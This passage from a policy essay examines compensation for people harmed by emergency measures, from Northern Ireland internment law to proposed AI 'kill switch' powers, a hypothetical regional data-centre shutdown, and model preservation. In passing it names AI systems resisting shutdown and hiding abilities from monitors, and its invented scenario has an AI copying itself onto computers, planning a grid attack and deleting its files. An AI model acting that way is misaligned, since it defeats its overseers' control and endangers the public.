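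*Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* (Ekins and Laws 2025), a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, reports that in February 2024 the High Court in Belfast ruled that the two sections violated the rights of another internee, Patrick Fitzsimmons, to a fair trial and to his possessions. It adds that the Labour government that took office in July dropped the appeal and in December proposed to repeal the sections.

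In January 2025, after an earlier paper by Ekins and Laws criticised the repeal, the opposition asked Prime Minister Keir Starmer whether his government would pay Adams. Starmer promised to look at "every conceivable way" of preventing the payment. On 14 October the government removed sections 46 and 47 from its draft repeal order and published replacements in a new Troubles Bill (Morgan 2025, *How Labour put the hokey cokey into Troubles legacy law*).

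The replacements, clauses 89 and 90 of the Bill as introduced, provide that a junior minister's order always counted as the secretary of state's own. A government statement, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), acknowledges that Adams and others like him will therefore get no compensation. In May 2026 a minister still cited the clauses on custody orders as a reason for the Bill (Hansard, 2026). The Commons passed the Bill by 330 votes to 178 on 20 October (The Irish Times, *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*, 2026), and the House of Lords debated its principles on 2 December (4ni, *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, 2026).

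The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The 2023 bar still appears to be in force, because a British court can declare an Act incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. The internees cannot claim now, and they will not be able to claim later if the Bill passes with those clauses.

The government has a reasonable case against paying Adams himself. It says that the grounds for detaining him were sound and that Whitelaw would have made the same decision. Ekins and Laws add that by the time Adams tried to escape, the commissioner's decision had replaced the minister's order. But some internees may have been harmless, and the Bill does not distinguish them from Adams.

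Ekins and Laws also wanted to exclude claims made more than six years after the detention, which is harder to justify. In July 1974 the government's own legal adviser, J. B. E. Hutton, wrote that a court would probably require the secretary of state to consider each case personally. The opinion became public only under a rule that opened government papers after 30 years, and Adams learned of it in 2009. A six-year period for claims would have ended long before the state released the evidence.

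### Making a promise harder to break

A statute promising redress would have given the internees a clearer right, but the same Parliament could have repealed it. Several devices make repeal harder.

| Device | How a later government could still avoid paying | What the device does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rank | Amend the constitution, or persuade judges to read it narrowly | Judges willing to resist the government in a crisis |
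| Treaty duty | Ignore an international ruling, or leave the treaty | Much for people whom the state detained lawfully |
| Prepaid fund | Pass a law taking the money back, or leave it unspent | A decision on anyone's claim |
| Independent assessor | Narrow the eligibility rules, or withhold staff | Money |
| Automatic inquiry | Limit its terms of reference, or withhold papers | Payment |
| Duty to keep records | Destroy files in breach of the law | A court or office that will hear the claim |

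A promise of redress has the strongest formal protection when it is in a constitution, but few constitutions promise anything to people whom the state detains lawfully. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" only for private property that the government takes. Canada's section 48 is part of an ordinary statute.

American law gives some protection to contracts, too. In 1933 Congress cancelled insurance policies that the government had sold to servicemen during the First World War. The Supreme Court held in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that the policies were property and that Congress could not cancel them merely to save money, but it described pensions as gratuities that Congress could withdraw. A legislature could try to use this distinction by passing a statute that gives each detainee a contract for compensation on the day of arrest. A court might still call the contract a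 gratuity, because the detainees, unlike the servicemen, would have paid nothing for it.

Treaties come closest to binding a later government from outside, as the crew binds Ulysses in Jon Elster's example, because other states and international judges are beyond that government's control. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires an effective remedy for anyone whose rights a state violates. The Covenant does not list this duty among the provisions that a state may never suspend, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, concluded in General Comment 29 (2001) that the duty continues during an emergency. A state may adjust its procedures, but the remedy must still be effective. The Covenant also has no withdrawal clause, and the committee holds that no state can leave it.

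A general comment is not binding, however, and the duty to provide redress applies only to violations. Article 5(5) of the European Convention, under which Lawless received nothing, has the same limit. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain's derogation had covered internment in Northern Ireland. Treaties therefore offer much more to victims of abuse than to anyone who has suffered a justified wrong.

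Domestic courts may also be unable to enforce a treaty against their own parliament. In May 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled on other parts of the Legacy Act in *Dillon*. As an article in the New Law Journal explains, the court confirmed that British judges will not set aside an Act to enforce the Convention unless a statute clearly requires it. Lower courts in Belfast had set aside the Legacy Act's immunity for people suspected of crimes during the conflict because they believed a statute did require it. That statute gave domestic effect to a separate promise, made by the United Kingdom to the European Union, not to reduce certain rights in Northern Ireland after Brexit.

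The Supreme Court read the promise much more narrowly and reversed the lower courts on this point. Murray (2026) criticises its reasoning as "highly inventive" in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland's Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*. The lower courts' rulings suggest that a treaty can seriously constrain a later government if a statute requires judges to put it ahead of other Acts. But the promise has to be specific enough that a later court cannot easily narrow it.

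A fund and an assessor work better together than separately. South Africa's fund has plenty of money, but victims outside the closed list have no independent body that can award them any. Canada has an assessor, but the assessor can hear an appeal only after a minister has decided the claim. If claims succeeded automatically when nobody decided them within, say, 90 days, ministers would gain nothing by delaying. The law could also require the state to deposit money for each detainee when the detention begins. In the invented example, ministers would have to find $500 million while still in office, although they would get back the deposit for any detainee who turned out to have been dangerous.

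An automatic inquiry and a duty to keep records cost much less. They compensate nobody, but they can preserve a claim until a government or court is willing to hear it. The Adams case began with a legal opinion that survived in the files, and most of the Kenyan claimants failed partly because their individual records were gone. A duty to keep records needs a penalty, or officials may gain by breaking it. One possible penalty is a presumption in the claimant's favour wherever the state has lost the file.

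### Whether governments respond to costs

In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson doubts that making a government pay will change its behaviour in the way economists expect. He argues that governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones. A firm's owners lose profits when it pays damages, but when a state pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and the minister who signed the order loses nothing unless voters notice and care. On this view, the budget official in the invented example has much less influence than the arithmetic suggests.

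Compensation could make a harsh measure easier to adopt. People who expect payment have less reason to fight the measure, so a minister who promises compensation might face less opposition to detaining 10,000 people.

The British cases partly support Levinson. Opponents of compensating Adams objected mainly to giving public money to a republican leader, and the amount mattered little. The Treasury did care about the tens of millions that Burmah Oil wanted, but it responded by abolishing the debt. MacDermot also told Parliament that the commander had not considered compensation when he ordered the destruction in 1942, which is likely, since the Japanese army was a day away.

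One reply is that paying damages has political consequences, because a government that spends $500 million on them cannot spend it on hospitals or tax cuts. This is more convincing for a town than for a large country like the United States, whose federal government spends $500 million in less than an hour. The legal scholar Christopher Serkin argues that the constitutional duty to compensate property owners should apply differently to local governments than to higher ones. Most declared emergencies involve national governments, which can borrow.

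If politicians respond mainly to political pressure, a promise of redress can apply that pressure directly. Stephenson (2008) argues in *The Price of Public Action* that courts should often make constitutionally doubtful policies harder to enact. Governments usually know better than judges how much a policy matters, and one that accepts the extra difficulty probably has a serious reason. A parliament could do something similar by requiring the minister to publish the number of detainees every week, defend the compensation bill in a debate, and hold a vote before extending the detention. These requirements would not have stopped General DeWitt in 1942, when removing Japanese Americans was popular. They might have had more effect by 1944, when the government was still holding people in camps although senior officials no longer believed in the reason for it.

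Levinson's argument also concerns only deterrence, which is one purpose of compensation. If the state owes a harmless detainee compensation, it owes the money whether or not the payment deters anyone. Levinson considers such arguments from fairness "at best contestable and incomplete". They are certainly contestable, but they are a firmer basis for a promise of redress than the hope that a frightened cabinet will consider the cost.

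### Whether compensation becomes a price

Other critics have the opposite worry, that governments will be too willing to pay. If the law requires a government to pay $50,000 for detaining a harmless person, ministers may come to think they are allowed to do it as long as they pay.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) suggests how this can happen. It reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was abolished. Parents seem to have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and started treating it as a service they could buy. Ministers differ from these parents because they would not pay for redress themselves, but that might make them even less reluctant to commit wrongs.

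In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a distinction that helps state the problem more exactly. A *property rule* protects a right if others may take it only with the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. A *liability rule* protects it if others may take it without consent but must then pay a sum that a court or official sets. A judge applying a property rule would order the detainee's release, while under a liability rule the detainee would stay in the camp and receive $50,000. The objection is that promising compensation replaces the property rule protecting liberty with a liability rule.

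Kontorovich (2003) argues in *Liability Rules for Constitutional Rights* that, in mass detentions, letting the government detain people and compensate them can be better than a property rule, which would require it to buy their consent. A government cannot bargain with thousands of suspects in a few days, and anyone who really was dangerous would refuse to sell their freedom. Property rules also make judges choose between releasing everyone and upholding the detention. Kontorovich argues that courts are unwilling to impose mass release on society, so they avoid finding any violation and leave large groups of victims, often from vulnerable ethnic minorities, with nothing. If judges could order payment without release, they might be more willing to rule for the detainees.

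*Korematsu* fits this account well. The price objection compares a tariff with a prohibition that courts enforce, but the Supreme Court did not enforce one in 1944. The government owed nothing for excluding Korematsu from his home, whereas even a low tariff would have required it to pay something.

A state can also pay compensation without giving up the prohibition. Canada's Emergencies Act forbids emergency orders that intern citizens because of their race, whatever the government is willing to pay, but also provides compensation for people harmed by unlawful measures. A statute can provide that payment never makes a detention lawful and that a judge can always order release. It can also raise the daily rate as the detention continues, so that the state pays far more for holding harmless people for three years than for a panicked mistake in the first week.

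Some of the danger would remain, because judges who know that the detainees will receive money may feel less urgency about releasing them. That could harm detainees like Mitsuye Endo. While her case was pending, officials offered to let her leave the camp if she agreed to stay away from the West Coast. She refused and remained in detention so that the courts would have to decide whether the government could hold her.

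## Redress for AI emergency measures

Governments have proposed more emergency powers against dangerous AI than they have used, so legislators can still promise redress before anyone suffers losses from them. The main American bill contains no such promise, and a British proposal contains a partial one.

### Powers to shut down AI

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a system resisting a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing ten deaths that its developer did not intend. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20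 million a day.

The company can ask the secretary to reconsider and can then go to a federal appeals court. Hospitals and firms that use the system get only a notice of how the order might affect them. The bill provides no compensation for anyone, and no immunity for a company that breaks its contracts by obeying the order.

Without a compensation clause, American law would probably not compensate the losses. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would dig more useful metals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners were owed nothing, because the government had not taken over the mines or used them. Customers have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court denied compensation to a company that had lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the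 steelmaker's whole output.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The clause had Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru supporters (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). The Commons debated the Bill on 16 June (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) and sent it to the House of Lords without the clause.

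Two peers then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would let a minister shut down data centres or widely used AI systems if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

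The British clause would let the High Court order compensation. But ministers would not have to tell anyone except the operator of the data centre or the provider of the AI system about the right to apply for it. The wording also seems to tie that right to the minister's enforcement powers, such as the power to close premises on suspicion of an offence. An operator that obeyed the first order at once might therefore have no claim under the clause, and a hospital that lost its records system almost certainly would have none.

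The UK government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could go on developing or misusing the same models elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government preferred other powers. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Ministers were also considering limits on access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

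In October the UK government proposed powers to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

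Some older laws would allow similar measures. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers confiscate or destroy property in an emergency "with or without compensation". Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. Canada's Emergencies Act lets the cabinet prohibit the use of specified property, which could include a data centre.

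| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could lose | Redress in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill | The company and everyone who uses its system | Court review for the company, notice for users, no compensation |
| Last-resort clause (UK) | Proposal that ministers opposed | Data-centre operators and everyone who relies on them | A court may order compensation, apparently only for operators and AI providers |
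| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | In force | Owners of confiscated or destroyed property | Compensation only if ministers choose to provide it |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | The developer and businesses that use its model | No compensation |
| Emergencies Act (Canada) | In force | Anyone harmed by a ban on using a data centre | Compensation for any person, and immunity for officials who act in good faith |

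Other proposals would restrict the whole industry. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Builders and landowners would lose the most and would struggle to get compensation under the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property.

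International proposals go further, since a system that one country shuts down might keep running in another. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty that would limit the training of powerful AI and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites. Two of the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that states should be ready to bomb an unauthorised data centre if nothing else works. An American whose chips the government seized could claim just compensation under the Constitution, but the family of a night guard killed in the bombing of a foreign data centre probably could not.

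### The designation of Anthropic

The US government has already used a security measure against an AI company without declaring an emergency. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

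The courts have disagreed about two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

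The government's argument is hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep enough control of their models to stop them.

Neither ruling gives Anthropic any money. The government owes nothing for a lawful designation, and if the designation was unlawful, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set it aside but not award damages for lost business. A contractor that spent money replacing Claude has an even weaker claim, because its loss was indirect.

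The California ruling also suggests how a government might abuse an AI emergency power. A minister who can shut down a dangerous system can use the same power to punish a company that has displeased the government, and will cite security in both cases. Any promise of redress has to cover both, preferably without waiting for a court to decide whether the shutdown was a response to danger or a punishment.

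### How often AI harms lead to compensation

People harmed by AI itself have seldom received compensation. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents recorded in a public database before December 2024. They found compensation in 65 incidents (about 6 per cent), and AI companies paid it in 53 of those. DoorDash, for example, paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over misleading tipping practices. Those responsible for the harm issued public statements much more often, in about half of the incidents.

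The 6 per cent figure is rough. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements, and some lawsuits were unresolved. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify most of the incidents, and it agreed with human coders 87 per cent of the time. A 13 per cent error rate is high when only about 6 per cent of incidents belong in the category. Some incidents may also not have harmed anyone badly enough to justify compensation. But even if the true share were twice as high, most incidents would have ended without compensation.

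One reason is that responsibility for an AI product is spread across many companies. A clinic's booking service may use one company's model, another's data and a third's data centre. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a faulty output can be very hard to trace back through such a chain, and that each company can easily blame another. The paper distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A shutdown order stops or prevents one harm but creates losses for which other people may need compensation.

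Those people would know who had caused their losses, because the state would have issued the order. They would find it harder to show that the state owed them anything.

### A thirty-day shutdown

Suppose a government finds signs that an AI system has copied itself onto computers in one region and is preparing to attack the national power grid. Officials cannot tell which computers it is using, so they order every data centre in the region to shut down for 30 days. Like detaining a hundred suspects when only some are dangerous, the order also affects data centres that the system is not using.

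Hospitals lose their records and booking systems, postpone operations and send patients elsewhere. About 20,000 small firms lose an average of $20,000 each, and 1,500 of them close for good. These are the losses, all invented:

| Who loses | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hospitals | $160 million |
| Small firms | $400 million |
| Other businesses and public bodies | $640 million |
| Data-centre operators | $300 million |
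| AI developers | $900 million |
| Total | $2.4 billion |

One of the small firms employs six people and sends appointment reminders for clinics. It normally takes in $100,000 a month. During the shutdown it has no revenue but saves $30,000 in costs, so it loses $70,000.

Before the emergency, parliament had passed a no-fault clause similar to section 48 of Canada's Emergencies Act. Compare it with a clause that pays only claimants who prove that the government made an error:

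| What people learn afterwards | No-fault clause | Clause requiring proof of error |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown was necessary | $70,000 | Nothing |
| The shutdown was a mistake | $70,000 | $70,000, if the firm wins its case |
| Nobody can ever tell | $70,000 | Nothing |

If engineers later find copies of the system on several machines, with a working plan to disable the grid, the shutdown was necessary. The firm has still suffered a justified wrong, or at least a loss it bore for everyone else's safety, so it receives compensation under the no-fault clause.

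The government could still try to avoid paying by disputing the amount. Suppose the attack would have cut off the region's power for 60 days. Without the shutdown, the firm would have lost about $140,000, so the government might say that it had saved the firm $70,000 and owed it nothing. American courts used similar reasoning about the San Francisco house that was going to burn anyway. A clause therefore has to measure the loss against an ordinary month of business, ignoring what the danger might have done. This is fair because the shutdown protected the whole country, while only one region bore the losses.

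**The shutdown proves mistaken.** Engineers discover that a faulty monitoring program had produced all the signs of danger. The firm can now receive compensation under either clause, but ministers can admit the fault without increasing that compensation only under the no-fault clause. The firm may still deserve an apology, and the public deserves an inquiry into the faulty program.

If the system existed, it deleted its files when the shutdown began. No attack takes place, and nobody can ever tell whether the shutdown prevented one or there was never going to be one.

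Suppose analysts had put the chance of a real attack at 20 per cent. If a shutdown always stops an attack, a quiet month was certain in either case, so the quiet month is no evidence for one explanation over the other. The chance that the danger was real stays where it was:

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

Under the clause requiring proof of error, the result depends on what counts as an error. If an error is an unreasonable decision, the firm loses. A 20 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $500 billion is an expected loss of $100 billion, which easily justified a shutdown costing $2.4 billion. If an error is a false alarm, the firm seems to win, because the alarm was probably false. But the government's own analysts produced the 20 per cent estimate. A government facing large claims would be tempted to adopt a higher one, and the firm could not check it, because the files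 are secret or gone.

Parliament could instead make the government prove that the danger was real. In uncertain cases nobody has the proof, so whichever side has to prove its case loses, although the firm's $70,000 loss is the same either way. The government would therefore lose almost all of these cases, and the clause would have the same effect as a no-fault one after several years of litigation.

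In a similar case in August 1998, American missiles destroyed Sudan's El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory, which US officials linked to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link, and the public evidence never settled the matter. He sued the US government for $50 million, but in 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because judges could not review the president's decision to treat the factory as enemy property.

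Uncertain cases may be common with AI, because one danger is that a system will hide what it can do. The AI Kill Switch Act would help a little by requiring companies to preserve a system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with data about its operation. Investigators could then test the system after the emergency, but they might still not be able to tell what it would have done if nobody had stopped it.

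### Large losses and a levy on developers

A national government could pay $2.4 billion, but a longer shutdown of several regions might cost a hundred times as much. A compensation clause therefore can't promise full payment for every loss, but it can set an order of payment, with injuries and deaths first, then small firms and hospitals, and large companies last. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue can survive a bad month, and it can arrange to use data centres in several regions more easily than smaller firms can.

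Ordinary insurance would not fill much of the gap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American courts mostly ruled that business-interruption policies did not cover closures, because the policies required physical damage. Switching off a data centre causes no physical damage either, so such policies would probably not cover the loss.

Developers could pay through a levy. Suppose large developers earn $200 billion a year from AI and pay 0.25 per cent of that into a fund. The fund would collect $500 million a year, and after three years it could cover all the losses in the example except the developers' own. Collecting the money before an emergency matters because a developer whose system caused one might soon be bankrupt.

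The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. In March 1979, two days after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children living nearby to leave. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The families did not have to show that the evacuation had been necessary.

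Paying redress quickly also saves money. The reminder firm might survive if it received $70,000 within a few weeks. If the money took two years to arrive, the firm would already have closed, and its owner would have lost a business worth perhaps $250,000.

If a levy on developers covers every claim in full, a shutdown costs the treasury almost nothing, and the government has one less reason to keep it short. The state should therefore pay part of each claim, perhaps a fifth.

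### Developers that created the danger

A clause that compensated "any person" would give $900 million of the $2.4 billion to AI developers, possibly including the one whose system caused the emergency. Few taxpayers would accept that. If whoever creates a danger should bear its cost, that developer should get nothing. But a rule that excludes only that developer doesn't work when nobody can tell whether there was any danger or whose system caused it.

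Excluding every developer above a fixed size, using limits like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would be simpler. These companies would pay the levy and could not claim for lost income. The rule is hard on a careful developer that loses a month's revenue because of a competitor's system, but that developer knew its business might require such a shutdown and earned the profits in the meantime. Data-centre operators are a more difficult case, because some only rent out computers while others belong to AI developers. I would exclude those owned by AI developers.

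The treatment of Anthropic shows the danger of barring large developers from ever claiming compensation. A government could use a supposed emergency to ruin a company it disliked and owe it nothing. The exclusion should therefore end if a court finds the measure unlawful. Large developers would still have to prove illegality, which the clause does not require of other claimants, but they have the lawyers to do so.

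There is also an argument for partly compensating developers. Like a farmer with sick cattle, a developer that expects a report to lead to an uncompensated shutdown has a strong reason to delay it. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on penalties and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if a system is copying itself. A fund could return part of the levy to developers that report a danger promptly, so that reporting would cost them less than staying silent.

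### Urgency and secrecy

Officials might hesitate to order a shutdown if they knew it would cost $1.5 billion in compensation, and a few hours' hesitation could be disastrous when an AI system is spreading.

A good redress clause would add no steps before a shutdown order. It would make officials who acted in good faith immune from lawsuits and allow claims only after the shutdown had started. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, even an appeal by the company does not suspend the order.

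The cost of compensation would also rarely change a sensible decision. If the attack would cost $500 billion, a shutdown that costs the government $1.5 billion in compensation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.3 per cent. Without compensation, the government would pay only $50 million in administrative costs, and it would act whenever the chance was above 0.01 per cent. Compensation therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between 0.01 and 0.3 per cent. In that range, the shutdown would do more expected harm than good, and officials ought to hesitate. Real officials will not have such exact probabilities, and if Levinson is right, they will think more about voters than about the treasury.

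Secrecy is less of a problem for a no-fault clause than for most kinds of redress. A government may have good reasons to hide how it detected a dangerous system, since the details could help someone build another or help the system avoid detection. A claimant who had to prove error would need those details, but under the no-fault clause the reminder firm needs only its accounts and the dates of the shutdown.

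The dates of a shutdown have to be public. If officials secretly told the data centres to close and blamed a technical fault, the firm would not know that it had a claim. The law could require the government to announce the area and length of every shutdown within a week, and to give its reasons confidentially to an independent inspector. The inspector could publish the reasons once they no longer needed to be secret, which would also make abuse harder to hide.

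### Victims abroad

A shutdown can harm people in other countries. A clinic abroad may unknowingly keep its patients' records in the region that the government shuts down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to notify each user where practicable, possibly including the clinic, but the clinic would get no compensation. Like the Kenyans who sued Britain, its patients would have no vote in the country whose government harmed them.

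The clause could cover anyone harmed by the shutdown, whatever their nationality. Domestic voters might object to paying foreigners, but a levy on developers weakens the objection, because developers earn part of the money from foreign customers. The practical problems are harder, since officials would have to check accounts in many languages and some claims would be false. A foreign government could check its own citizens' claims and submit them together.

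A treaty that let states shut down or attack data centres abroad could require them to pay for the resulting damage even if they were not at fault. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 places a similar duty on states that launch objects into space, for damage those objects cause on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million without accepting liability. Canada received only about half of what it claimed, but it did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless.

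### Deaths

In the example, 300 patients die after hospitals postpone their treatment. Doctors would have expected 270 such deaths in a normal month, so the shutdown probably caused about 30, but nobody can say which ones. Each family can show only a 10 per cent chance that the shutdown caused the death, so under a "more likely than not" test they all get nothing, although the state almost certainly caused some of the deaths.

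The clause could set compensation in proportion to the probability that the shutdown caused the death. If the full sum for a death is $1 million, each of the 300 families would receive $100,000. The total would be $30 million, the same as paying the full sum to just the 30 families whose relatives died because of the shutdown. This would pay 270 families for deaths the shutdown did not cause and give the other 30 far too little. It still seems better than paying nobody, and the order did postpone treatment for all 300 patients.

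Everyone should receive the same sum. The fund that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 paid the families of the dead between $250,000 and about $7 million, mainly because the law tied payments to lost earnings. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later argued that any future fund should pay the same for each death.

Even if a minister is right to shut down a hospital's computers to save the power grid, patients who die as a result have still been wronged, and no payment makes up for their deaths. A law can at least reduce the number of deaths. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential services to a backup system or an older version of the AI. Requiring hospitals to practise working without their usual systems would probably save more lives than any compensation clause.

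### Debts to AI systems

A shutdown would also stop the AI system itself. It is unsettled whether AI systems have interests that can be harmed. In case they do, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, to interview models before retiring them, and to record their preferences.

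Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic apologises "if any of our models have been harmed or wronged" by its past mistakes. The company accepts responsibility for its actions and adds that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

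William Hague's statement on Kenya named the torture plainly but denied Britain's liability for it. Anthropic's apology has the opposite defect, because the company accepts responsibility without knowing whether there was a wrong. A conditional apology is probably the most that anyone can honestly offer while that is uncertain. Anthropic's remark about commercial pressure deserves more suspicion, because it resembles a minister's plea of necessity and nobody forced the company to compete.

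Other developers reject the idea. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, partly because people would campaign for its rights.

Keeping the weights is the more useful promise because it leaves some restitution possible. If people later conclude that a model was wronged, someone could run it again. The AI Kill Switch Act would also preserve the weights of a system that the government shut down, although for investigators rather than for the system's sake. But no outside body enforces Anthropic's promise, and the company's constitution makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. A government could therefore override the promise by ordering the company to delete a dangerous model.
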